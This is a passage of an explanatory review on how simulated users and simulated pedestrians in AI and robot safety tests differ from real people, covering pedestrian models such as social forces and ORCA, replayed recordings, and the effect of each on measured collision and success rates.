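# Simulated people in AI safety tests and how far their reactions match real ones

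## How a simulated person enters a safety test

A simulated person is a program or recording that stands in for a human while engineers test a machine. The machine may be a delivery robot, a self-driving car, a chatbot or an AI agent (a language model that also takes actions, such as changing a booking). Simulated pedestrians and drivers follow written rules or a model learned from recordings, or they repeat a recorded movement. Tests of conversational systems mostly use a simulated user, a language model prompted or trained to play the human side of a conversation. Both kinds of test produce a number, such as a collision rate or the share of requests resolved, and readers usually want to know from it how the machine will perform among real people.

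KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that Trudy Perez, who was 73 and working as a parking attendant at Arizona State University in 2023, has sued the robot company Starship Technologies. Her lawsuit alleges that a robot crossed in front of her and then, as she walked behind it, reversed and knocked her down. To simulate that encounter, a programmer has to decide whether the pedestrian walks on behind the robot once it has passed, waits, or jumps back when it starts to reverse. That choice determines whether the test records an injury.

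Sometimes a person's reaction causes the harm. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that a bus driver in Tallinn braked sharply in October 2026 for a delivery robot that had entered a crosswalk against a red light. Standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured. A simulation in which every driver brakes gently might have recorded the same event as a near miss.

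Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people and language models play the same airline and shop customers in conversations with a customer-service chatbot. The people used phrases such as "This is ridiculous... why can't you just waive the fees". The simulated customers more often tried another approach politely, with lines such as "On second thought, let me try giving you my email instead." A test that uses only these polite customers doesn't show whether a chatbot would keep to company policy when a customer is angry.

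These stand-ins are reactive, meaning that what they do next depends on what the tested system just did. In a replay, recorded human behaviour plays back unchanged whatever the tested system does. *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark built on replay, explains that the movements are real and the run is reproducible, but nobody reacts to the tested car. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its driving model among reactive road users but tests it among replayed ones, because testing among reactive ones would mix the model's quality with that of the program predicting everyone else in the score.

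Replaying recorded traffic removes one confounder but adds another, because the recorded people were reacting to a different driver. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran four driving systems through the same scenes with replayed and with reactive traffic. Over 656 paired episodes, collisions that were not the tested car's fault fell from 195 with replay to 9 with reactive traffic. Their rule for "not at fault" covers cases where the car was standing still or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. Such collisions would be expected when a recorded driver keeps going through a spot that was empty in the recording but is now occupied by the tested car. Replay also undercounted the collisions that the tested car did cause.

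In robotics, the sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's results in simulation and in reality. Here the term means the difference between a system's results with simulated people and with real ones.

Testers accept this gap for practical reasons. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) describes real people as expensive, slow and hard to standardise, whereas a program can repeat the same encounter for each new version of the software. Rare harms add to the expense, because a tester needs about 30,000 encounters without an injury to be 95 per cent confident that a robot injures someone less than once in 10,000 encounters. A live test also puts its participants at risk, because nobody has yet established that the system is safe.

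### The score and its error

Call the tested system S, the simulated person H and the real people whom the system will meet P. The tester runs S with H many times and gives each run a value, say 1 for a collision and 0 for none, or 1 for a request resolved. The average estimates an expected value, and the error is the distance from the one that matters:

error(S) = E[value | S with H] − E[value | S with P]

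This formula expresses the sim-to-real gap, and both of its terms include a person. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that a requirement such as "the car shall not collide with pedestrians" concerns the car and the pedestrians together. Testers therefore have to check the combination. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) makes a similar point about conversations and counts the simulated user as part of the measuring apparatus.

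*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of simulated drivers can change a planner's measured collision rate. It tested one driving planner, the program that chooses the car's path, in runs of eight seconds and changed only the simulated drivers around it. The planner's collision rate was 1.53 per cent among replayed drivers and 2.33 per cent among drivers following a standard car-following rule. Among learned drivers, it ranged from 1.45 per cent for a reactive model to 8.92 per cent for one that did not update from moment to moment.

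Testers generally cannot measure a simulated user's error once and subtract it from every result, because the error can differ from one system to another. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) write the probability of a whole conversation as a product with two factors per turn: the probability of the user's message, given everything so far, and the probability of the system's reply. When the system changes, the user follows the same rule for responding but has to respond to a different set of conversation histories.

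For an encounter with a single human reaction, the error then works out as

error(S) = Σ f(s; S) × [H(r | s) − P(r | s)] × c(s, r; S)

where the sum runs over all situations s and all reactions r. The term f(s; S) is how often system S puts a person in situation s. The bracket is how much more often the simulated person shows reaction r there than real people do. The last term, c(s, r; S), is the expected harm once that reaction has happened. The simulated person's inaccuracy sits in the bracket, but S sets the weights on either side of it. A stand-in can be hopeless in some situation and still give an exact score for a system that never brings the situation about. In longer interactions the same discrepancy arises at every turn, with s now meaning the entire history, and an early wrong reaction also alters which situations come later.

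Tennenholtz and colleagues give a numerical example. A shopping agent can recommend either of two items; customers buy one 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half its conversations ended in a purchase. Developers then train a simulated user on those conversations, each labelled afterwards with its outcome, and the simulated user reproduces the 50 per cent rate. A new agent that always recommends the more popular item has a true success rate of 80 per cent, but its simulated rate stays at 50, which is 30 points too low.

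Recordings of pedestrians have a related weakness, because they contain little data on situations the recorded drivers were rarely in. Li and colleagues fitted their simulated pedestrians' decisions to step into the road to real crossings, but had to assume the effect of a vehicle giving way because the data rarely showed it. That assumed value would matter a good deal in a test of a cautious new car that gives way often.

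How much the error varies from system to system has to be measured, and the variation may sometimes be small. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their customer-service comparison with a different agent, the order of the simulated users from most to least human-like stayed largely the same. This suggests that the simulators' relative quality is fairly stable across agents, but it doesn't show whether each agent's score was off by the same amount.

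### Two robots that change places

A made-up example shows how the error can reverse a verdict. In 100 of every 1,000 encounters, Robot A's path crosses a pedestrian's. The robot keeps moving, and they collide unless the pedestrian yields. Robot B stops abruptly whenever anyone comes near. This causes people to walk into it from behind in 20 of every 1,000 encounters, whether or not the person in front yields.

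| Collisions per 1,000 encounters | Person always yields | Person yields 80% of the time | Person yields half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Robot B | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With a simulated pedestrian who always yields, robot A looks perfectly safe and robot B looks dangerous. If real people yield half the time, robot A is two and a half times as dangerous as robot B. In the formula, robot A produces the conflict with frequency 0.1, the simulated person's probability of failing to yield is 0.5 lower than a real person's, and each failure causes one collision. The error is therefore −0.05, or 50 too few collisions per 1,000 encounters. The error for robot B is zero because it never creates the situation in which the simulated person is wrong.

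*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compares several chat assistants, each trained against a different simulated user. One practised with a language model told simply to play a user, and another with a version that was also given personas, such as an impatient one. The first assistant scored 88.5 points to the second's 87.6 when the test user was the plain role-player it had trained with, but 72.9 to 80.3 when the test user was a model trained on real people's messages. Both test users were simulated. The paper also reports a study with 283 human participants. In simulation, training with the plain role-player had raised the assistant's score by 20 points over its untrained version, but people preferred the trained version 50.6 per cent of the time, which is no detectable preference.

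Results can also reverse in driving tests, and not always because other people react. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) compares planners before and after tuning. In an open-loop test, which checks a planned path against the recorded one without carrying it out, the tuned version of a planner called Qwen-Drive did slightly better than the original. When the plans moved the car among replayed traffic, the tuned version scored 0.32 to 0.44 lower than the original on a composite driving score. The loss was nearly the same when the traffic could react. For this planner, letting the car's own mistakes accumulate mattered far more than whether anyone responded to them.

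### Finding failures, ranking systems, estimating rates

How realistic a simulated person must be depends on what the tester wants to learn. Finding failures demands the least realism. Corso and colleagues define it as a search for any sequence of events in the environment that makes the system violate its safety requirement, regardless of how often that sequence occurs. A crude simulated pedestrian is enough if it can react in the way that exposes the fault and a real person could plausibly do the same. Pedestrians who never yield would expose robot A's fault at the first conflict, even though no real town's population behaves that way, while a million runs with pedestrians who always yield would miss it. A test that finds no failures is therefore only as informative as the range of reactions it simulates. Finding a failure also gives little idea of the overall danger, because these searches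 tend to converge on a single failure, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes. Even identifying the most likely failure requires some model of how probable different human reactions are.

Ranking systems requires more accuracy, but not full accuracy. A test ranks two systems correctly whenever the errors in their results differ by less than their true results do, so an error that affects both equally doesn't change the order. In the robot example, a test with a simulated person who yields 70 per cent of the time gives the wrong collision rate for robot A but still puts robot B ahead. The order changes only if the simulated person yields more than 80 per cent of the time. In Li and colleagues' driving tests, the order of the four planners also stayed the same, even though replay increased not-at-fault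 collisions about twentyfold.

The cancellation fails when the simulated person does not respond to the difference between the systems. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user who asked two agents for a channel package including a logo and a banner. The simulated user called both results "perfect", although one agent delivered image files and the other delivered only text prompts for making the images elsewhere.

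The same study suggests that resembling people and ranking systems well are partly separate abilities. Each of its six simulated users ranked nine agents, and Zhou and colleagues compared these rankings with one derived from real users' reactions. The closest ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.67 with the real one, which means it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order. Another simulated user resembled real users more closely, both across the whole group and within individual sessions, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.44, or 26 pairs. A difference of four pairs is weak evidence, and a language model labelled both the real and the simulated reactions. Still, the result is a reason to test a simulated user on the task it will be used for.

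Estimating rates is the most demanding use of simulated people, and claims like "fewer than one injury per 10,000 encounters" depend on it. Corso and colleagues define the failure probability as an average over everything the environment might do, weighted by how likely each event is, so an error in any frequency can shift the estimate. If real people yield 50 per cent of the time and the simulated ones 60, the estimate for robot A is off by 10 collisions per 1,000, even though the same simulated people would have found the fault and ranked the robots correctly. Conversational tests are similarly sensitive. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that one agent's success rate moved by up to nine percentage points when only the model playing the customer changed.

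A correct total does not prove that the simulated people are right. Chen points out that a simulated population can match real customers on average while erring in opposite directions for those who will eventually buy and those who will not. Because these errors offset each other, the overall rate can go wrong as soon as the mix of customers changes or a new system treats the two groups differently.

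## What the standard pedestrian models assume about people

Programmers who need simulated pedestrians usually use one of two published rules, the social force model or ORCA, or replay recordings of people walking. The equation or recording determines how each simulated person reacts to a robot. We can therefore work out before running a test which real collisions it is likely to miss, and which collisions it is likely to show that wouldn't happen with real people.

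### Social forces

Helbing and Molnár (1995), in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, treat a walker as if forces were pushing on them. The forces stand for the walker's motives. Slightly simplified, the model is

acceleration = (desired velocity − actual velocity) / τ + repulsion from people + repulsion from walls + attractions + random variation

The first term pulls walkers back to the speed and direction they would choose on an empty street. Helbing and Molnár set the average desired speed at 1.34 m/s and the relaxation time τ at half a second, so a walker who has lost speed regains about 63 per cent of it in that time. Repulsion from other people falls off exponentially with distance. For someone standing still d metres away, measured between the two centres, the published values give

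repulsion = 7 × e^(−d/0.3) m/s²

This repulsion comes to 1.3 m/s² at half a metre, 0.25 at one metre and less than 0.01 at two. When the other person is moving, the zone of strong repulsion stretches ahead of them, roughly as far as they will walk in two seconds. Influences from outside a 200-degree field of view count half as much. The attraction term covers friends, street artists and shop windows, and it fades with time. The random term breaks ties between equal options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Helbing and Molnár left attractions and random variation out of their simulations for simplicity.

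These equations allow collisions, and whether one happens depends on the parameter values. Suppose a robot has stopped directly in a walker's path, and the two touch when their centres are 0.6 m apart. By then the repulsion has slowed the walker by only about a tenth, so the walker hits the robot at roughly 1.2 m/s. The repulsion balances the forward pull only at 0.29 m, which is inside the robot. Around that point the equations also make the walker bounce back and forth. Preventing this would require a repulsion range of at least four times the desired speed multiplied by τ, or about 2.7 m, but the published range is 0.3 m. *On Oscillations in the Social Force Model* (2015) derives conditions of this kind for one pedestrian approaching another who stands still.

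A simulated walker who is slightly off the robot's line does accelerate sideways, but how much depends heavily on whether the robot is moving. With the robot one metre ahead and 10 cm to the side, the walker accelerates sideways at 0.02 m/s² if the robot is stationary and at 5 m/s², some 200 times as much, if it is approaching at 1 m/s. Because simulated walkers barely react to a stopped robot, a cautious robot that often stops, like robot B, would be in collisions that most real people would avoid by walking round it.

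Later versions add body radii and other forms of the force, and modellers refit the parameters. Johansson, Helbing and Shukla (2008) tested how much this helps in *Specification of a Microscopic Pedestrian Model by Evolutionary Adjustment*. They filmed pedestrians in Budapest and Stuttgart, then let the model move one person at a time for 1.5 seconds while everyone else followed their recorded tracks. With refitted parameters, the position predicted by the 1995 form of the force was off by 59 per cent of the distance walked, compared with 66 per cent when assuming that everyone keeps their speed and direction. A force that also depends on the walkers' relative velocity cut the error to 39 per cent. The review *Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics* (2013) likewise concludes that a good fit needs a force that depends on velocity.

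When fitting their model, Johansson and colleagues averaged only the middle 30 per cent of the errors to keep untypical behaviour from distorting the fit, but untypical behaviour is much of what safety tests are meant to find. They also found that, for each video, a broad range of values for the strength and reach of the repulsion fitted almost equally well. Recordings of ordinary walking therefore only loosely determine how sharply a simulated person should swerve when something comes close.

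Distance may be the wrong variable. Karamouzas, Skinner and Guy (2014), in *Universal power law governing pedestrian interactions*, analysed 1,500 recorded walks and found that the strength of avoidance depends on the time left until two people would collide. It falls with the square of that time and fades out at around three seconds. Two people walking towards each other therefore react strongly while still far apart, whereas two people side by side hardly react. At a closing speed of 2.3 m/s, people are almost 7 m apart three seconds before they would collide. The data contain only people avoiding people, so the same law may not hold for robots, but it suggests that the 1995 walker reacts too late to anything standing in the way.

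### ORCA

Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA) models movement as a choice among velocities rather than a response to forces. Jur van den Berg, Stephen Guy, Ming Lin and Dinesh Manocha published it in 2011 in *Reciprocal n-body collision avoidance*. Each agent, whether robot or simulated person, repeats the same calculation many times a second.

It starts with the velocity obstacle: all the relative velocities that would bring the agent into contact with its neighbour within a set look-ahead time. On a diagram this is a cone with its tip cut off. If the present relative velocity lies inside the cone, the agent looks for the smallest change, u, that would take it to the edge. It then makes itself responsible for half of that change and leaves the other half to the neighbour. Its permitted velocities v are those that satisfy

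(v − (v_A + u/2)) · n ≥ 0

where v_A is its present velocity and n is the direction pointing straight out of the cone at the nearest edge. These velocities fill a half-plane. Every further neighbour adds another half-plane, and the agent picks, from the velocities that lie in all of them, the one closest to the velocity it would prefer. In a crowd so dense that no velocity qualifies, it takes the one that breaks the limits by the least.

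A robot moving at 1 m/s and a person walking at 1.3 m/s are 6 m apart and heading straight towards each other. They touch if their centres come within 0.6 m. The smallest change in their relative velocity that avoids contact is 2.3 × 0.6/6 = 0.23 m/s, almost all of it sideways. Each makes half the change, 0.115 m/s. When they meet 2.6 seconds later, each has moved 0.3 m sideways and they just pass. They also agree on which side to pass, because both calculate from the same relative position and velocity.

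ORCA is mathematically guaranteed to prevent collisions only if every agent does its half of the avoiding. *SocNavBench* (Biswas, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for robots that move among pedestrians, states this condition as all agents using the same planning policy. It also describes a common test method called self-play, in which every simulated pedestrian runs the same algorithm as the tested robot. Testing an ORCA robot this way comes close to assuming the result, because the theorem already rules out collisions as long as a permitted velocity exists and the robot can adopt it at once. Real wheeled robots often can't do so, and Biswas and colleagues note that the guarantee no longer holds once the limits of real motion are added afterwards.

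### Recorded walks

SocNavBench replays the recorded movements of pedestrians while a robot crosses the scene. It has 33 scenes, with an average of 44 pedestrians each, and logs a collision whenever the robot hits someone. Biswas and colleagues assume that the recorded path is the one the person preferred, so a robot is rated poorly if it would have forced a detour. They consider this reasonable for dense flows on wide pavements, though they note that someone alone in a hospital corridor may walk down the middle but would normally move to one side for anybody coming the other way.

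ORCA normally assumes that the robot and the pedestrian each do half of the work of avoiding a collision. Replayed pedestrians don't react to the robot, so Biswas and colleagues made the robot responsible for all of it. This makes sense within the benchmark, but it means that the tested robot is more accommodating than an ordinary ORCA robot, which would still plan for people to do their half.

Some researchers instead delete one pedestrian from the recording and put the robot in that person's place. The remaining people had made room for the deleted person, so they will appear to step aside for a robot that takes a similar route, even though they are not reacting to it.

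### A head-on meeting

The differences are easiest to see when a robot and a person walk straight at each other. Say that they need 0.6 m of sideways movement between them, and that the robot moves 0.3 m and relies on the person for the rest. Let s now stand for the share of the 0.6 m that the person supplies. They pass if

0.3 + 0.6 × s ≥ 0.6, that is, if s ≥ 1/2

| What the person does | Share s | Total sideways movement | Result |
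|---|---|---|---|
| Clears the way completely | 1 | 0.9 m | They pass with 0.3 m to spare |
| Takes half, as in ORCA | 0.5 | 0.6 m | They just pass |
| Notices late and moves 0.12 m | 0.2 | 0.42 m | They collide |
| Walks straight on, as in many replays | 0 | 0.3 m | They collide |
| Steps 0.3 m to the same side as the robot | −0.5 | 0 m | They collide head-on |

The threshold of one half is too strict for a robot that keeps recalculating. If the person has not moved aside by the next update, an ORCA robot adds half of the sideways speed still missing, so it supplies one half of the speed needed, then three quarters, then seven eighths. After four updates it supplies 94 per cent, which takes less than half a second at ten updates a second. In the 6 m example, it would comfortably avoid a person who never moved aside. They would still collide if the robot saw the person late, had no room to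 move further, or committed to its 0.3 m without looking again.

The same arithmetic applies to a simulated person who runs ORCA, but the effect is less desirable there. If the robot does nothing to avoid a collision, the simulated person has done 94 per cent of the avoiding after four updates. A robot that never gives way can therefore get through a crowd of ORCA pedestrians with as few collisions as one that does.

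Replanning doesn't always help when two walkers disagree about which side to pass on. *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa* (Siebinga, 2024) simulates the dance in which two people keep stepping into each other's way. Each simulated walker has a plan, assigns probabilities to where the other will go, notices changes about half a second late, and replans when the perceived risk passes a personal threshold. In a perfectly symmetrical meeting, both can repeatedly step to the same side. The dance happened less often when both walkers had the same expectation about which side to pass on, and more often when their expectations clashed. Two ORCA agents cannot get into this situation because they always agree on a side.

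Mutual hesitation seems to be uncommon among people. In *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking*, Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland (2026) had 45 pairs walk toward each other 40 times per pair. Mutual hesitation was so rare that they ran extra trials with instructions designed to provoke it. They also found that sometimes only one person clearly moved aside, so even between people, avoidance need not be shared equally.

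In *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2016) sent a robot across the path of seven volunteers at a constant 1.4 m/s. The robot never adjusted its course, so the volunteers had to do all the avoiding, and they always managed it. In 29 per cent of the 243 trials, they had been on course to pass first but gave way, and they never went first when they had been on course to pass second. ORCA would probably also get the passing order wrong, because the smallest change of velocity usually lets a pedestrian who is slightly ahead stay ahead.

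The volunteers knew that a moving obstacle might interfere with them, and the paths crossed at an angle. *Waist rotation angle as indicator of probable human collision-avoidance direction* notes that this left people's behaviour in head-on meetings unclear. It also reports that when the same group gave the robot a human-like way of avoiding people, walkers treated it much as they treat each other. If so, s depends on the robot, and no single value will suit tests of different robots.

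How often people give way also varies between encounters. In *Human Height Is Positively Related to Interpersonal Dominance in Dyadic Interactions* (Stulp, Buunk and colleagues, 2015), assistants walked in a straight line against the flow of a Dutch shopping street and avoided eye contact, which is fairly close to how a robot that does not give way behaves. The study's statistical model predicts that 54 per cent of pedestrians stepped aside for the shortest man and 84 per cent for the tallest. When pedestrians did not give way, there was some bodily contact in 70 per cent of cases, even though the assistant dodged at the last moment.

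This spread matters more than the average. Suppose half the people on a street clear the way completely and half don't react. Their average share of the avoidance is one half, the same as in ORCA. But with the robot that moves only 0.3 m, half of the real encounters end in a collision and none of the simulated ones do.

### Which way the errors point

Tests with cooperative simulated pedestrians are likely to miss collisions. In the basic version of ORCA, each agent has everyone's exact position and responds at the next update, while real people look at their phones. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) walked alongside delivery robots about 72 cm tall in a crowded part of Seoul. Few pedestrians looked down, and near-collisions and last-moment sidesteps were frequent. People consistently made way in the end, and the robots rarely did. ORCA pedestrians would also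 make way in a test, but not as late as real people do. That delay matters because a slower pedestrian can fall in an encounter that someone else avoids by sidestepping with half a second to spare.

A model meant to be cooperative can still produce too many collisions rather than too few, as when a social force pedestrian walks into a stopped robot. Li and colleagues varied how a car behaved towards a pedestrian. Social force pedestrians collided with it in 22.5 per cent of cases, and in 10 per cent once ORCA was added. Pedestrians in their own model, which was fitted to real crossings, collided in under 1 per cent. The prediction that cooperative agents hide collisions therefore holds much better for ORCA among slow, visible robots than for avoidance models in general.

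Replay should err mainly by producing collisions that would not really happen, as it did with the replayed cars in Li and colleagues' study, where 98 per cent of the collisions that were not the tested car's fault were rear-end collisions. But recordings made without a robot contain nobody who is startled by one or curious about it. *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), a field study of bystanders, describes passers-by who stared at a robot, stopped to watch, came closer or took photographs. In a quieter district of Seoul, Cheon and Shin saw people handle the robots' antennas and open their food compartments. Replay leaves out the risk created when someone suddenly stops beside a robot or reaches into its path, so a low collision count in replay may understate the real danger.

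Neither published rule makes pedestrians approach a robot out of curiosity by default. The attraction term in the social force model could in principle draw a walker towards a robot, but a programmer has to switch it on and choose its strength. ORCA has no such term, so the programmer would have to give a curious pedestrian a different preferred velocity.

These models were built for purposes other than measuring injuries. Helbing and Molnár wanted to help planners of stations and shopping streets, and their model does that well. Without being programmed to, its simulated crowds form lanes, about four on a walkway 10 m wide, and the two sides take turns at a narrow door, as real crowds do. These patterns appear even when the model is quite wrong about individuals. ORCA also works well among robots that all run it, where its assumption that each one does half the avoiding is true.

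Building cooperation into a robot's planning can keep it moving through a dense crowd. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument from earlier work that a robot may otherwise freeze, even if it can predict everyone's path perfectly, because it doesn't expect anyone to make room. But if a tester also builds the assumption that people will make room into the simulated pedestrians, no run can show whether that assumption is justified.

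Biswas and colleagues defend replay by arguing that any reactive pedestrian model includes its designer's assumptions about speed and personal space. They add that a laundry robot in a hospital should keep out of the way of patients and nurses anyway. In that case, setting s to zero is a sensible requirement. Passing the test shows that the robot can manage without those people's help, though a robot that fails might still be safe among people who would move out of its way.

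Helbing and Molnár limited social forces to standard situations, in which people react automatically, and assigned new or complex situations to models of decision-making. Whether meeting a delivery robot still counts as a new situation probably depends on the street. In both of Cheon and Shin's districts, the robots had been running for more than a year. People often stopped for them in the quieter district, but almost nobody did in the busy one.

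## What navigation trials show about simulated pedestrians

The equations behind simulated pedestrians suggest where they will go wrong, but only trials can show how much this changes a robot's score. Most trials use a navigation benchmark, which the expert guidelines *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) define as a system, such as a simulator, that can run robots and pedestrians in well-defined scenarios and score the result. The guidelines also describe a protocol from a robotics group at Google, with scenarios such as a frontal approach and a blind corner. The protocol fixes where the robot starts and finishes but gives only a short description of what the human should do, so people could react quite differently in two laboratories that both follow it.

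### The same robot among different pedestrians

The cleanest experiment, in *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018), tests the same robot with simulated pedestrians who can see it and with ones who cannot. In the CrowdNav simulator, the pedestrians start on a circle 4 m in radius and walk to the opposite side, using the ORCA algorithm to avoid each other, while the robot makes its way through them. A robot that also used ORCA collided in 57 per cent of 500 runs when the pedestrians could not see it, and in none when they could. The comparison is slightly uneven because Chen and colleagues added 0.1 m of virtual radius in the visible setting to keep the robot at a comfortable distance.

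In CrowdNav, everyone converges on the centre, so dodging one person can put the robot in front of the next. CADRL is an earlier policy (the rule that turns what a robot senses into its next movement) that its designers trained by trial and error. Its figure fell from 22 per cent to 3 per cent between the two settings. That drop is harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues rewarded the learned robots differently in each setting.

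Real pedestrians presumably fall between these extremes. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates pedestrians who respond to the robot only some of the time. Each pedestrian runs ORCA, and a random draw decides whether the robot is one of the neighbours it avoids. A filter prevents rapid switching between seeing the robot and ignoring it. The table gives the percentage of 500 runs that had a collision, with 20 pedestrians in each run.

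| Robot's policy | People respond 70% of the time | 50% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 3 | 9 | 22 |
| Social forces | 32 | 52 | 69 |
| AIG-GST (learned, predicts where people are heading) | 6 | 14 | 18 |
| H2INT (Shen and colleagues' own) | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The ORCA robot's collision rate rises sevenfold although nothing about the robot has changed, and it falls behind AIG-GST. The gap between the two is small at 30 per cent but clear in a second test with 30 pedestrians and unfamiliar layouts. When people in that test were most responsive, ORCA collided in 5 per cent of runs and AIG-GST in 8 per cent. When they were least responsive, ORCA collided in 26 per cent and AIG-GST in 15 per cent. A tester choosing between them would need to know how often people respond to a robot, but Shen and colleagues picked their probabilities to produce easy and hard crowds, not from observation. Their tables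 also seem to contain a copying error. The results for another policy, DS-RNN, are identical in all six columns for pedestrians who respond half the time and for pedestrians who never respond, so differences of a few points deserve some caution.

Pérez-Higueras, Otero and colleagues (2023), in *HuNavSim*, simulate people who stop and stare at a robot, approach it out of curiosity, keep away in fear or deliberately block its path. They ran three planners ten times each in a passing and a crossing scenario with ordinary pedestrians, and no planner hit anyone. In a third scenario, with mixed types of people, the planners came within about 1 m of the ordinary pedestrian, 0.75 to 0.8 m of the curious one and 0.15 to 0.21 m of the one who blocked the way.

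When a simulated pedestrian is programmed to approach the robot, the distance between them is poor evidence about the planner, because a programmer decided how close the pedestrian comes. A count of near misses should therefore record who moved closer. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) makes a similar distinction in training, where the robot loses 50 points for an active collision with a person and 3.5 for a passive one.

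The mix of people also matters. In *PopNavShift*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer questions about robot encounters on behalf of 600 invented people, then converted the answers into walking speeds, reaction delays and other settings. They ran three controllers for a wheeled robot through the same 312 episodes with each of eight such populations, for 7,488 runs in total. Across all populations, a controller that pulls aside early to let people pass hit pedestrians in 5.4 per cent of runs, compared with 2.6 per cent for one that swerves late and 2.1 per cent for ORCA.

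Tan and colleagues then made 202 of the invented people hurry. This reversed the order of the controllers in 22 per cent of comparisons based on how long they delayed pedestrians, but in only 9 per cent of those based on the robot's own travel time. Haste shortened the delays caused by the late-swerving and ORCA robots but lengthened those caused by the robot that yields early. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that these results are not evidence about real people in a hurry. How often the rankings reversed also depended on the simulation's model of how people walk. On a smaller set of episodes, swapping that model raised the reversal rate for average delay from 11 to 35 per cent.

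### Simulated walkers and recorded ones

Recordings show what people actually did, so they can be used to check the models. In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reconstructed pedestrians' movements from videos people had filmed while walking through cities, and sent a simulated robot through 2,155 episodes. They then replaced the recorded people with two reactive versions. In one, walkers follow their recorded paths except when social forces push them away. In the other, a neural network called Trajectron++, which the team trained on 82,880 recorded tracks, predicts each person's next movements from those of everyone nearby, including the robot.

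Three robots of the same design, each trained with different pedestrians, went through all three versions. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each robot hit a pedestrian.

| Pedestrians in the robot's training | Tested with replay | Tested with social forces | Tested with Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 4.4 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Social forces | 21.1 | 7.6 | 21.8 |
| Trajectron++ | 5.7 | 2.3 | 5.2 |

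All three robots hit social force pedestrians less than half as often as replayed ones. Reactivity alone doesn't explain the difference, because Trajectron++ pedestrians also react, and the robots hit them about as often as replayed ones. Two reactive models of the same people on the same streets therefore produce collision rates that differ by a factor of more than two. The recordings can't show which model is more realistic, because nobody in them encountered these robots. However, the robots rank in the same order in every column.

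The robot that trained among social force pedestrians did worst among every kind of pedestrian, including the kind it trained with. Among social force pedestrians, it also spent three times as long within 1.2 m of people as the replay-trained robot did. It may have learned that people get out of the way. Several benchmark designers try to prevent this. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) makes the robot invisible to pedestrians so that it does not learn to force them to yield. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) gives much the same reason for using CrowdNav++, a newer benchmark in which people ignore the robot. In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, the pedestrians ignore the robot during training but react to it during the evaluation. Those reactions help the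 robot, so its score is probably higher than it would be among inattentive people.

Wang and colleagues also replayed the path of the person holding the camera. By the simulator's criteria, this walker hit a pedestrian in 21 per cent of episodes, compared with 3.7 per cent for their fully trained robot. People filming a city walk are unlikely to bump into somebody in every fifth 20-second clip, so the collision rule is probably too strict. It apparently gives the walker the robot's footprint of 0.7 by 0.5 m, and it relies on distances estimated from ordinary video, which may be wrong. The simulator may still rank robots correctly, but its collision rate is not an estimate of how often a robot would hit someone on those streets.

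Recordings of people near robots can help estimate how far a robot diverts people from their paths. In *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking*, Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz (2024) added a force from the robot to the social force model and fitted it to JRDB, a set of pedestrian tracks that a mobile robot recorded. Running the model with and without that force gives the estimate, which is only as accurate as the fitted force. They call this a proof of concept.

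### Comparing one benchmark with another

Different benchmarks can produce contradictory rankings. In SocNavBench, where simulated pedestrians replay recorded human walks, Biswas and colleagues found that a robot steered by social forces had pedestrian collisions in none of 33 episodes. ORCA had them in 8, a learned policy called SA-CADRL in 14, and a planner that ignored people in 23. In Shen and colleagues' test, the social force robot was by far the worst and ORCA was one of the best.

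The pedestrians may have caused this reversal, but too much else differed to be sure. The two groups used different versions of the robots in different layouts, and Biswas and colleagues made their ORCA robot responsible for all of the avoiding. Crowd size alone has a large effect. The robot in *TASC* (2026) hit pedestrians in 4.5 per cent of runs with five people and 17.4 per cent with ten. The pedestrians in those runs sometimes stop at random and don't all react equally, and the paper warns that its figures are not directly comparable with results from tests where pedestrians can't see the robot.

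Collision rates can also differ between simulators that use the same pedestrian model. Wang and colleagues' replay-trained policy hit social force pedestrians in 1.8 per cent of the video-based episodes. After longer training, it hit them in 13.8 per cent of 160 scenarios in Arena, another simulator whose pedestrians follow social forces. The Arena robot had to travel 18 to 22 m, past up to 14 people, and build its map from its own camera.

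### Robots that freeze

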